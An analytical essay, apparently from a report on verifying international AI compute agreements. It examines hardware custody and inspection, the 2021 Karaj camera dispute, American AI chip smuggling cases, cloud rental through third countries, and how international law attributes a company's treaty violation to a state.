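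Joint custody can show whether one side acted without the other. Baker and colleagues apply the idea to the computers that re-run declared work. The verifier would supply and guard the machines, while the inspected state would control what information left the room. Two seals on one box, one from each party, work similarly. An outsider would have to break both seals, but either party could open the box and then replace its own. If inspectors found the verifier's seal broken and the inspected state's intact, they would suspect somebody with access to that state's seals.

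After installation, the most useful evidence is a continuous record of who handled which hardware. Cankaya's draft would have the verifier monitor everybody who enters or leaves the data centre and which devices they handle. It also suggests inspection teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another, to make bribery harder. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected state accompany the inspectors throughout, which protects the state from espionage and the inspectors from false accusations. A good record could identify the person who opened a box, but not who gave the order. It also wouldn't cover tampering that happened before installation, in a factory or a lorry.

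Random inspection detects widespread tampering as well as random sampling detects false records, but it is bad at finding a single altered device. If one device in 10,000 has been altered, inspecting 300 at random gives a 3% chance of finding it. A saboteur who needs to set off only one alarm would probably escape, unless the alarm itself led inspectors to the right device.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technologies that are not ready yet, if states let the inspectors in.

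Cankaya's draft also proposes that the parties agree in advance on a procedure for investigating anomalies. The procedure would involve increasing levels of disclosure and always end in a finding of either technical error or malice. The draft leaves the details open and invites suggestions. Such a procedure would be valuable, but in a case of tampering it would also have to identify the culprit, which a finding of malice doesn't do.

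### The missing recorder at Karaj

In 2021, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, disagreed over damaged monitoring equipment. The agency had four cameras in a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Bloomberg News' *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021) reports that in February Iran stopped inspectors from visiting but let the cameras keep filming. Iran said it would release the recordings if its 2015 nuclear agreement with world powers came back into force.

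On 23 June, a blast hit the workshop. Iran initially suggested that it had foiled a sabotage plot, but satellite images later showed that parts of the roof were missing. Iran blamed Israel.

Iran then removed the cameras. The IAEA described what followed in a series of reports titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the first in September 2021. On 9 July the agency asked to check the cameras. It got no reply and asked again in August. Inspectors saw them on 4 September, 73 days after the blast. One camera was destroyed, and its storage medium and recording unit were missing. Another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered and sealed the storage media from these three without examining them.

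Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site* quotes an unnamed Iranian official as saying that the sabotage destroyed the storage device. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi doubted that it had simply vanished, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*.

The agency's November report adds that the remains included no fragments of the missing parts. That makes Iran's explanation less likely, since a blast would normally leave some debris. But Iran had collected the remains without inspectors present. Somebody might have cleared the fragments away with the rubble or removed an intact recorder, and the agency had no record of those 73 days to show which happened. Even if another state carried out the attack, Iran could have taken the recorder afterwards.

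On 12 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could service the agency's equipment in Iran and replace its storage media. Inspectors did so everywhere except the Karaj workshop, where the IAEA reported that Iran turned them away on 26 September. Iran said the agreement did not cover the workshop, and Grossi replied that it covered every location.

Iran also said that its authorities were investigating whether "terrorists have used the Agency cameras to launch an attack", according to a statement quoted in the IAEA's November report. Iran asked the agency to waive the monitoring cameras' legal immunity so that Iranian authorities could examine them.

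Grossi categorically rejected the suggestion. He argued that the cameras were ordinary commercial models and that the agency had checked them on delivery and kept track of them since. This was a good answer, but it relied on the agency's own records, which a suspicious government does not have to accept. Grossi did not waive the immunity, but he offered to let Iranian officials inspect the cameras with agency inspectors present.

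A deal on 15 December restored access. According to the IAEA, Iranian security and judicial officials would examine a sample camera with inspectors present, and the agency would install new cameras by the end of the month. Examining a sample could reassure Iran about the model, but not about the particular cameras that had been in the workshop. ISNA's *Iran voluntarily allows IAEA to replace its damaged cameras with new ones* (2021) reported that Iran agreed because it had completed its checks on the damaged cameras and the agency had taken steps to condemn the attack. Calling the decision voluntary also let Iran avoid conceding that it had owed the agency access.

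The agency installed the cameras on time, but they were soon redundant. In January 2022, Iran said it would make the parts in Esfahan instead, so inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj and set up cameras at the new workshop, as the IAEA reported in March. Iran later moved the Karaj machines to Natanz. Inspectors there found the seals still in place and concluded that the machines were not operating, according to the IAEA (2022).

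Recordings from the agency's cameras stayed in storage in Iran. A later report, IAEA (2022), attributes the damaged equipment and lost data at Karaj only to "an incident".

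## Who owned and used the chips?

In the invented case, inspectors might know the name of everyone who entered the data centre in State C and still not know who paid for the chips or whose model they trained. To find out, they have to trace ownership from the manufacturer to whoever holds the chips now, and trace use from a job that ran on the chips back to whoever ordered it. A government that wants to hide its involvement can put intermediaries into both chains.

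Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from American export controls, which since October 2022 have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. These rules are one country's law, so a Chinese company that buys smuggled chips does not break an agreement between states. But smugglers have to hide where the chips are and who uses them, much as somebody breaking a compute agreement would.

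### Resale and shell companies

An ordinary sale of AI servers, the computers that hold the chips, leaves plenty of records. The buyer places an order and names the end user, who will operate the machines. The seller's compliance staff check that claim. The manufacturer notes the serial numbers, a bank processes the payment and a carrier files shipping papers. If the buyer resells the servers, it creates a second set of records, perhaps in another country. Each seller usually knows only its own customer, so investigators have to collect the records one company at a time. They can trace the servers only as far as the first company that lied, kept no records or is beyond their reach.

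A shell company does little or no business of its own, and its name appears on orders and bank transfers in place of someone else's. Hao Global, in Texas, was one, and US attorney Nicholas Ganjei said it had virtually no assets (KEDT, 2025). The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), which announced the investigation as Operation Gatekeeper, says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million by wire transfer from China.

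The Wire China, a news magazine, reconstructed the scheme from court documents. In October 2024, Hao Global paid the computer maker Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 circuit boards, each built to carry up to eight Nvidia H100 chips. The end user was a company in Shenzhen, which the court documents do not name, but Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Lenovo says that Hsu falsified his paperwork, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

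For his next order, Hsu named a Thai AI company as the end user, but the payments showed that the real buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of exactly that amount. A shell company with no money of its own has to pay with someone else's, and banks keep a record of both transfers.

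It was harder to establish who controlled Fortune Global. On paper, one person owns all of it. But somebody had set up its website with an email address belonging to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers had described Fortune Global in a regulatory filing as Shengda's subsidiary. Even if Shengda controlled it, a logistics company presumably wanted the chips for a customer, and The Wire China does not identify one.

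A crude shell company can work for a while. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never taken part in a property deal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China through Malaysia or Thailand, and the conspirators received over $3.89 million from China. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 H200 chips.

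### Dummy servers

Serial numbers should be harder to fake than an end user's name, because an inspector can check the number on a machine against the manufacturer's list. In a case involving servers from the Californian company Super Micro, prosecutors allege that the smugglers faked the machines as well.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes how the scheme allegedly worked. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, and Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, got executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. False documents presented this company as the end user. After delivery, a logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

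When the manufacturer's auditors came in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed them non-working replicas. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the audit team recorded 2,107 servers. In December, before an inspection by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras filmed a broker named Willy Sun and another man using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them onto the replicas.

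Plugging in one of the replicas would have shown that it did nothing, and checking the chips' physical fingerprints would have shown that there were no chips. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels has no independent check on the record. But even a good inspection of the warehouse would have shown only that the servers were missing, not who had them.

### How investigators reached the smugglers

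Investigators needed more than records to break up the network in Operation Gatekeeper. Commerce Department agents intercepted Hsu's second shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, so he sent later ones through warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who ran a local IT business, had workers there cover Nvidia's name with labels reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a nonexistent company. The shipping papers described the contents as adapters.

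In early May, the agents received a tip about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse, sent an undercover agent there, and then removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them, according to The Wire China's account of the criminal complaints. Somebody connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom if a team could inspect the chips first. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly organised the team. He discussed the recovery in a group chat with employees of the parent company and representatives of Fortune Global and Shengda, so within a few weeks the ransom offer had revealed connections that the invoices had concealed.

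A treaty verifier could hardly investigate this way, because it would have no power to seize phones, run undercover agents or offer a suspect a lighter sentence in return for testimony. Sun's plea agreement, by contrast, obliges him to testify if American prosecutors ask. The verifier would have to ask the police of the country concerned for help, and that country's government might itself be a suspect.

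Even friendly governments find it hard to combine their evidence. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, and its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that Super Micro had given it only limited help. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* adds that the company disputes this. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have indicted nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips went to China, according to EconoTimes.

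### Accusations and convictions

In most of these cases, no court has decided whether the charges are true. Besides the three cases above, investingLive's *DOJ charges two in California over illegal exports of Nvidia AI chips* (2025) reports charges against two Chinese nationals who allegedly shipped chips through Singapore and Malaysia using a company called ALX Solutions. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) describes a $300 million case against Greg Lui, a California businessman. The Daily Signal reports that prosecutors in Georgia have charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English over an alleged conspiracy that began in May 2023 and included an order for more than $100 million.

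| Case | Accused | First alleged act | Charges | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Ho, Raymond, Li, Chen | September 2023 | November 2025 | All four charged |
| Gatekeeper | Hsu and Hao Global, Gong, Yuan | October 2024 | Announced December 2025 | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| Super Micro | Liaw, Chang, Sun | October 2023 | March 2026 | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
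| ALX Solutions | Two Chinese nationals | October 2022 | August 2025 | Both charged |
| Lui | Lui | 2023 | 2026 | Pleaded not guilty |

The ALX case may have produced a conviction. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reports that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in June 2026, which fits that case but could belong to another. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, but that plea does not convict the other two defendants. Liaw is due in court in May 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant, and AP notes that the court papers did not name it; the company identified itself on the day of the arrests. EconoTimes mentions that a judge excluded key evidence in one of five cases it surveyed, but does not say which one.

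The process is also slow. In the Super Micro case, about 29 months passed between the alleged start of the scheme and the charges, long enough for nine 90-day training runs. Hsu's case was much faster, with his arrest in May 2025 coming seven months after his first purchase. Both periods are counted from the first alleged crime. A verifier with good sensors might be alerted earlier, but it would still need time to investigate the intermediaries.

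### How many chips?

The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is the value of the orders, though press reports sometimes describe all of it as smuggled. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no total for the whole period. The value of the diverted servers could be anywhere between those two figures.

According to Lui's indictment, 100 servers with H100 chips were priced at more than $22 million, or about $220,000 each. At that price, with eight chips per server, $510 million would buy roughly 18,500 chips and $2.5 billion roughly 91,000. Servers with newer chips cost more, and if the average price were twice as high, the range would be about 9,000 to 45,000. So if the allegations are true, this one scheme moved at least nearly enough chips to equip the data centre in the invented case, and perhaps several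 times as many.

Public records reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that uses such records to trace smuggling, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong or China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together, the chips and shipments are worth about 3% of the $510 million. C4ADS describes its findings as an undercount because it included only chips that the available documents explicitly mention.

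What buyers could do with the chips also depends on how many end up in one place. Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centres out of smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense, although Nvidia has an interest in saying so. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, thinks that such smuggling schemes are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that leading developers need, but that research institutions or military users could run smaller ones. Smuggling would therefore threaten a compute agreement with a low limit more than one with a high limit.

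### Foreign subsidiaries

A company can also buy chips abroad openly through a subsidiary (a company it controls, usually by owning its shares). The subsidiary may have real staff and customers, and it does not need to lie to anybody. The relevant records are company registers, stock-exchange filings and accounts.

CBS News found two such companies in California in November 2026. RiCloud AI, in San Jose, is one of Nvidia's "preferred partners", and Nvidia counts sales to it as American in its filings. RiCloud's parent company, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen. The other company, Aivres, used to share the name Inspur with its Chinese parent, and changed it after the US government blacklisted several Inspur companies in March 2023. Aivres is not on the blacklist, and the government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

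The rule for assigning companies to countries can greatly change the totals. Nvidia used to report sales by the customer's billing address and now reports them by the location of the customer's headquarters. According to CBS News, the change revealed an extra $7.9 billion of 2024 sales to companies headquartered in China. A compute agreement that capped each state's chips would also need a rule for whether RiCloud AI's chips count towards the American or the Chinese total. The American licence rule of 16 November 2026 raises a similar problem. According to EconoTimes, it requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

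Company registers do not disclose who ultimately owns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS describes a web of ultimate beneficial owners (the people who actually control a company or profit from it) who "may have ties" to China, and public documents don't support a much firmer conclusion. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026. The company denies wrongdoing.

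### Renting chips in a third country

A cloud customer can use chips without owning or importing them, by sending work over the internet to machines that the provider runs. According to a New York Times analysis of trade records cited by CBS News, servers from Aivres went to two companies in Malaysia, Megaspeed and Aolani, which provided cloud services to the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance. Inspectors in Malaysia could have counted every chip and found none missing, even if Chinese companies were using them remotely.

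The provider would normally have the customer's contract, proof of identity, invoices, bank details, login times, network addresses, and a record of how many chips the customer used and for how long. It may also have logs of individual jobs. But customers who rent whole machines often install their own software, and the provider may then see little except electricity use and encrypted traffic.

Several things can prevent investigators from tracing who used the chips. The customer may have rented them on behalf of someone else, or sublet them. Its staff may log in through a computer in another country, so that the network address identifies only that computer. Or the provider may have deleted its logs after a few weeks to save space or protect its customers' privacy.

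Customer checks help only if someone acts on an odd result. In 2026, RiCloud AI agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky. The move into data centres could be legitimate, and Agencia said it was reviewing opportunities outside its main business. But to find out who would use the servers, a provider would have to identify Agencia's customers and any customers they served in turn.

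A customer could also split its work among providers. If four providers in four countries each hosted a quarter of the run in the invented case, each would see a job of 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, below the limit. All four could have complete and accurate records and still be unable to detect the violation.

Investigators can also start from a finished model. Shortly after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the reporter Leo Schwartz wrote that the Commerce Department had been looking into whether Chinese developers such as Moonshot use advanced American chips. A capable model is good evidence that somebody did a lot of computing but weak evidence of where, because the developer could have used smuggled chips, chips rented in Malaysia, or chips made in China.

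### The provider or its customer?

In the invented case, the local firm in State C is the cloud provider and the company from State B is its customer. The customer is the first suspect, because it controlled all the chips and had declared that it was only serving users. That declaration was false whether the customer trained the model itself or let a subtenant train it, although in the second case the customer may not have known what the subtenant was doing. The customer is innocent only if someone used the chips without its permission, most likely the provider's staff or an intruder.

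Login records are the most direct evidence of who used the chips. A job submitted with the customer's credentials from the customer's offices points to the customer, while one started from a console inside the data center points to the provider. But the provider keeps these records and is itself a suspect, so the verifier would want hashes of them made before the alarm to check whether they were altered afterward.

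Payments are harder to invent, because at least one bank and one other company will have a record of each. Running 10,000 chips for 90 days (21.6 million chip-hours) would cost about $43 million at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour. If the customer paid that but earned nothing from users, somebody else probably funded the work. A transfer of a similar amount to the customer just before each payment would show who, as it did with Fortune Global. If the provider used chips that its customer was already paying for, there might be no extra payment, which would make the provider's role harder to detect.

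A customer could run the training without the provider knowing. Kimpson's detector needed a probe on the chip's power supply to recognise training, so a firm that only cools the machines and sends out bills might honestly have no idea. This excuse becomes much weaker once the verifier reports an alarm. If the provider then kept the machines running for another two months instead of suspending the customer the same day, both companies would be to blame, the customer for running the training and the provider for letting it continue.

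### Profit or orders?

If investigators identify the company that trained the model, that company could have acted on a government's orders or for money. Money is the usual explanation in the export-control cases. Jay Clayton, the US attorney in the Super Micro case, said the defendants had lied "to drive sales and generate revenues". Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists, perhaps with a legitimate trading company, who notice how profitable reselling AI chips is.

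None of the Justice Department's announcements about Janford, Gatekeeper and Super Micro alleges that a government directed the smuggling. The Janford announcement lists China's ambitions in AI, including military uses, which give China a motive for wanting the chips but do not connect its government to the four defendants. By contrast, the department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* says that a Chinese company, i-Soon, hacked at the Chinese government's direction, and that two of the accused are Chinese officials who directed the hacks.

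Despite this contrast, China's government may still have had something to do with the chips. To convict someone of smuggling, prosecutors have to show that he knowingly exported the chips without a licence, but not who wanted them. They may never have looked for orders from a government, or may have preferred to keep secret whatever intelligence agencies knew.

Some facts make state involvement more likely without establishing it. Most of the institutions in C4ADS's count of university purchases have ties to China's government and defence industry, though a laboratory with such ties can also buy chips for its own research. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) found that the Chinese government owns part of one of Nvidia's main partners in Southeast Asia. A shareholder can influence a company, but owning shares isn't evidence that it ordered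 any particular purchase. US intelligence officials suspect a former Megaspeed executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset, according to CBS News. Beijing denies it, and the Justice Department says it has reached no conclusion. Even if the officials are right, that would not show that the government ordered Megaspeed's purchases.

A shell company or a false end user is weak evidence of government involvement, because a ministry and a private trader would use them for the same reason. Either one is about as likely to appear with a government involved as without, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Better evidence would be something rarely seen when a smuggler is seeking profit, such as payments from a state budget, an official in the smugglers' group chat, or a buyer that kept accepting losses.

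The prosecutions are also a biased sample, because they include only people who got caught. Several of them left messages on phones or let cameras film them, and an intelligence service would probably have been more careful. Any state-run purchases are therefore more likely to be among the undiscovered cases.

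## When does a company's violation count as the state's?

Suppose investigators have shown that the company from State B trained the model in State C. Under international law, this alone does not make State B responsible. A state is responsible for the conduct of its officials and of people acting on its behalf, but generally not for private conduct.

This rule could even determine whether there was a violation. A compute agreement would bind states, not companies. If each state promised only not to carry out oversized training runs itself, a company could train a model with three times the permitted computation without anyone breaching the agreement, unless the law treated the run as a state's act. A treaty can make states answerable for private acts, but where it doesn't, the general law applies.

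### The 2001 articles on state responsibility

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished a set of articles on state responsibility in 2001. International courts treat the articles' main rules on attribution as customary law, which binds states even though the articles are not a treaty. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaks one of its obligations. A training run could be attributable to State B in four main ways.

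Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as ministries, armies, courts, police forces and local councils. The state is responsible for what officials of any rank do in an official capacity, even if they exceed their powers or disobey orders. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that their rank gave them. Spain had defended this kind of rule in 1898, arguing that without it there would usually be no way to prove whether an agent had acted on orders. The rule removes one form of plausible deniability, since a government can't avoid responsibility for its organs by saying that it never gave the order.

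Article 5 extends this to bodies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise public authority. If a private railway company has its own police, for instance, their actions on duty count as the state's conduct, but the company's ticket sales do not. A company that licensed data centres for State B would fall under Article 5 when it issued a licence, but probably not when it trained a model to sell.

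Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the obligation. A government that gives a company lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the company will carry them out unlawfully. State B might exploit this by ordering a model good enough to pass certain tests, knowing that only an oversized run could produce one, and never mentioning the size of the run. Lawyers would then argue over whether breaking the limit was part of the job or clearly went beyond it.

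Finally, under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue, and that decision made it an act of the Iranian state. General approval is normally not enough, so State B could welcome its company's new model, or perhaps even use it, without adopting the training run.

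A government can try to avoid Article 11 by wording its statements carefully. When Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires in 1960, Argentina accused Israel of complicity. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called the captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied the charge.

### How much control is enough?

The text of Article 8 doesn't define control. The leading case is Nicaragua's claim against the United States, decided in 1986 by the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The Court found that American authorities had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main force of the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. A former leader of that force testified that the CIA also gave tactical orders, telling it in 1983 to spare farms and crops and in 1984 to do the opposite. Nicaragua argued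 that the United States was therefore responsible when contras killed and kidnapped civilians.

The Court held that even decisive American help with money, training, targets and planning did not make the United States responsible for these acts, because the contras could have committed them without American control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the acts occurred. Nicaragua had also pointed out that new American money preceded every offensive. The Court replied that the contras may have needed the money to attack, but this did not show that the United States had provided it to start a particular offensive.

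The United States was still responsible for its own acts, including supplying the rebels with a manual that advised "neutralizing" local judges and officials.

A different court adopted a looser test in 1999. Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb on trial before the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Some of the charges depended on whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia. The tribunal's appeals chamber held that "overall control" was enough. Yugoslavia had to have helped plan and supervise the forces' military operations, in addition to paying for and equipping them, but it did not need to have ordered any particular act.

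The International Court of Justice returned to the question in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men after taking Srebrenica in July 1995. Belgrade had given those forces substantial military and financial support and paid some of their officers' salaries. The Court nevertheless applied the effective control test, which required proof that Belgrade had controlled or given instructions for each operation in which the alleged violations occurred. It also considered whether the forces depended so completely on Belgrade that they were merely its instrument, in which case the law would have treated them as an organ of the state. It found that they had some real autonomy, and it held by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide.

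*The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (Cassese, 2007) explains that the Court rejected overall control on two grounds. The first was that the tribunal tried individuals, and a test suited to classifying a war need not be suited to deciding whether a state is responsible. The second was that overall control would hold states responsible for too much conduct that was not their own.

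Rowe (2025) calls effective control overly restrictive and wants the Court to adopt overall control in armed conflicts. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, preferred overall control where a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes. His *Dissenting Opinion* also says the Court should have either made Serbia hand over unedited records of its Supreme Defence Council or drawn inferences more freely. Access to evidence is a serious problem with effective control, because the accuser has to prove what orders a government gave and the government usually holds the records.

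Even so, the overall control test would probably not help a verifier much. Rowe argues for it in armed conflict and Al-Khasawneh for crimes with a common purpose, and a company that rents chips fits neither case. The appeals chamber in Tadić also required specific instructions or later public approval for the acts of an individual or a group without military organisation. So whichever court was right about Bosnia, State B would probably be responsible for a private company's training run only if the state's instructions or control extended to that run.

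### Four versions of the invented case

The result depends on who the tenant in State C is. In each version below, the run is the same size and the sensors record the same pattern.

| Who trained the model | State organ? | Effective control | Overall control, if it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry of State B, in its own data centre | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| A firm that State B owns | Usually not | Only if the government brought about this run | Yes, if the government helped plan and supervise the firm's work |
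| A private firm that State B subsidises | No | Only if the government ordered or controlled this run | Not on the strength of the money alone |
| A private firm that State B ignored | No | No | No |

If a ministry ran the data centre, investigators would only need to show that its staff trained the model as part of their work. The law would treat the run as State B's even if the minister said that a junior engineer had ignored a written ban on large runs.

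The answer would be less clear if the ministry blamed an AI agent. The 2001 articles refer to persons and entities, and nobody wrote them with software in mind. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that courts interpret them so that a state is responsible for any agent it deploys that was built to obey a treaty. That seems sensible, since a ministry could otherwise escape responsibility by giving an agent a vague goal and broad permissions. But the proposal does not address agents that private companies deploy, which would include the tenant's.

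Attribution is harder for state-owned firms. Baetens (2021) points out that they straddle the divide between public and private on which much of international law rests, and that states can "hide" behind them. A state is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because it owns or founded the company. A tribunal that settled claims between Iran and the United States after Iran's 1979 revolution did not hold Iran responsible for a state-owned oil company's seizure of property, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal did hold Iran responsible in another case, where the government had used its control of a company to achieve a particular result.

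The useful evidence would therefore be about this particular run. If the ministry that held the shares had told the board to train the model, or dismissed a director who objected, that would be strong evidence of state control, unlike a list of shareholders. The law also disregards a company's separate existence if the company is only a device for fraud or evasion, so a shell set up by State B to rent the chips would give it less protection than a real business would.

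A subsidised private firm is the case closest to the contras. Renting the chips for 90 days would cost about $43 million at the price assumed earlier. If State B gave the company a grant of exactly that amount a week before the run, investigators would know who had paid for the run. But by the reasoning in Nicaragua's case, the grant alone would not show that State B had planned or ordered it. Investigators would also need evidence such as a contract that specified the run, or messages in which officials approved its size.

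In the last version, officials knew what the firm was doing and decided not to ask questions. The run does not count as State B's under any of the tests. A government that wanted the model could find this convenient, since it would not need to instruct a company that already had a commercial reason to break the limit.

### Answering for a failure to act

A state that ignores a company's violation can still commit a wrong of its own. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop harmful acts from its territory, whoever commits them. A state that fails in this duty is responsible for its own inaction, but not for the violation itself.

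The standard authority is the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help, but the International Court of Justice found the evidence insufficient. In 1949 the Court still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched that coast so closely that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge, and it had not warned the ships. The Court referred to every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

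Albania lost because the Court found that it knew about an unlawful act in its territory. The Court said that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew, or should have known, about such an act. But because that control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

Under a duty to prevent, a state can be responsible for failing to stop a violation it did not commit, but the victim may still receive no compensation. In the Bosnian judgment, the International Court of Justice rejected the charge that Serbia had committed genocide but held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had failed to prevent it. It was enough that Serbia had influence over the killers, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and did nothing. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia gave orders or could certainly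 have stopped the massacre. But the Court refused to award compensation for this failure because nobody could show that an effort by Serbia would have averted the killings.

In the invented case, Corfu Channel applies more directly to State C, where the machines are, than to State B, where the company has its headquarters. Serbia's duty extended beyond its borders, but that duty came from the Genocide Convention. General law probably does not require State B to supervise what its companies do in someone else's data centre.

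State C's responsibility would depend a good deal on when the verifier warned it. At the assumed speed, the run would pass the limit of 10²⁵ operations on the 29th day. A warning on day 20 would give State C nine days to prevent the violation. A warning on day 40 would come too late for that, but State C could still stop the run, preserve the records and question the staff. A dated warning would also make it hard for State C to claim later that it had known nothing. To show what State C knew before the warning, the verifier would need other evidence, and an official who had carefully avoided finding out would leave very little.

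### Does the duty apply to computing?

Governments disagree about whether this duty applies to cyber operations. In 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts involving information technology. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal scholars wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, treats due diligence as binding law for cyber operations with serious adverse consequences for another state. Most of these scholars did not think the duty required states to monitor their networks in advance.

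France, Germany and the Netherlands have also described the duty as binding. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to support a general obligation, and Britain and Israel have expressed similar doubts. American reluctance matters especially for a compute agreement, which would almost certainly achieve little without the United States as a party.

Even the states that accept the duty might not apply it to a training run. Unlike a cyberattack, which damages another state's computers, training a model in a rented hall does no immediate damage, and other states object to it because it breaks an agreed limit. A verifier would therefore have trouble showing serious adverse consequences. It would have a stronger case if the agreement itself gave the other members a right that State C had allowed the tenant to violate.

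### Luo's proposal

Julian Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) proposes that states carry out their due diligence by regulating the companies that rent out computing power. Luo is concerned with "grey-zone" harm, such as AI-enabled influence campaigns, cyber operations and surveillance that wear down another state without amounting to a use of force. National liability laws usually apply only after the harm, and international law often helps in practice only when an operation crosses a legal threshold and someone can attribute it to a state. Luo wants regulation to start earlier, when somebody rents the chips.

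Cloud providers are well placed for this because they can identify customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. Luo builds on two earlier papers. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that providers verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers should be legally required to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and help enforce the rules.

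Luo argues that the duty of diligence belongs to the state, which meets it by regulating providers. He does not claim that international law places a general duty of diligence on the providers themselves. How much the state should demand of them depends on the severity and likelihood of the harm, what is known about the risk, the provider's control over the machines, the means reasonably available, and the provider's leverage over the customer. The state could require providers to identify customers, preserve records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity, and suspend access in particular cases.

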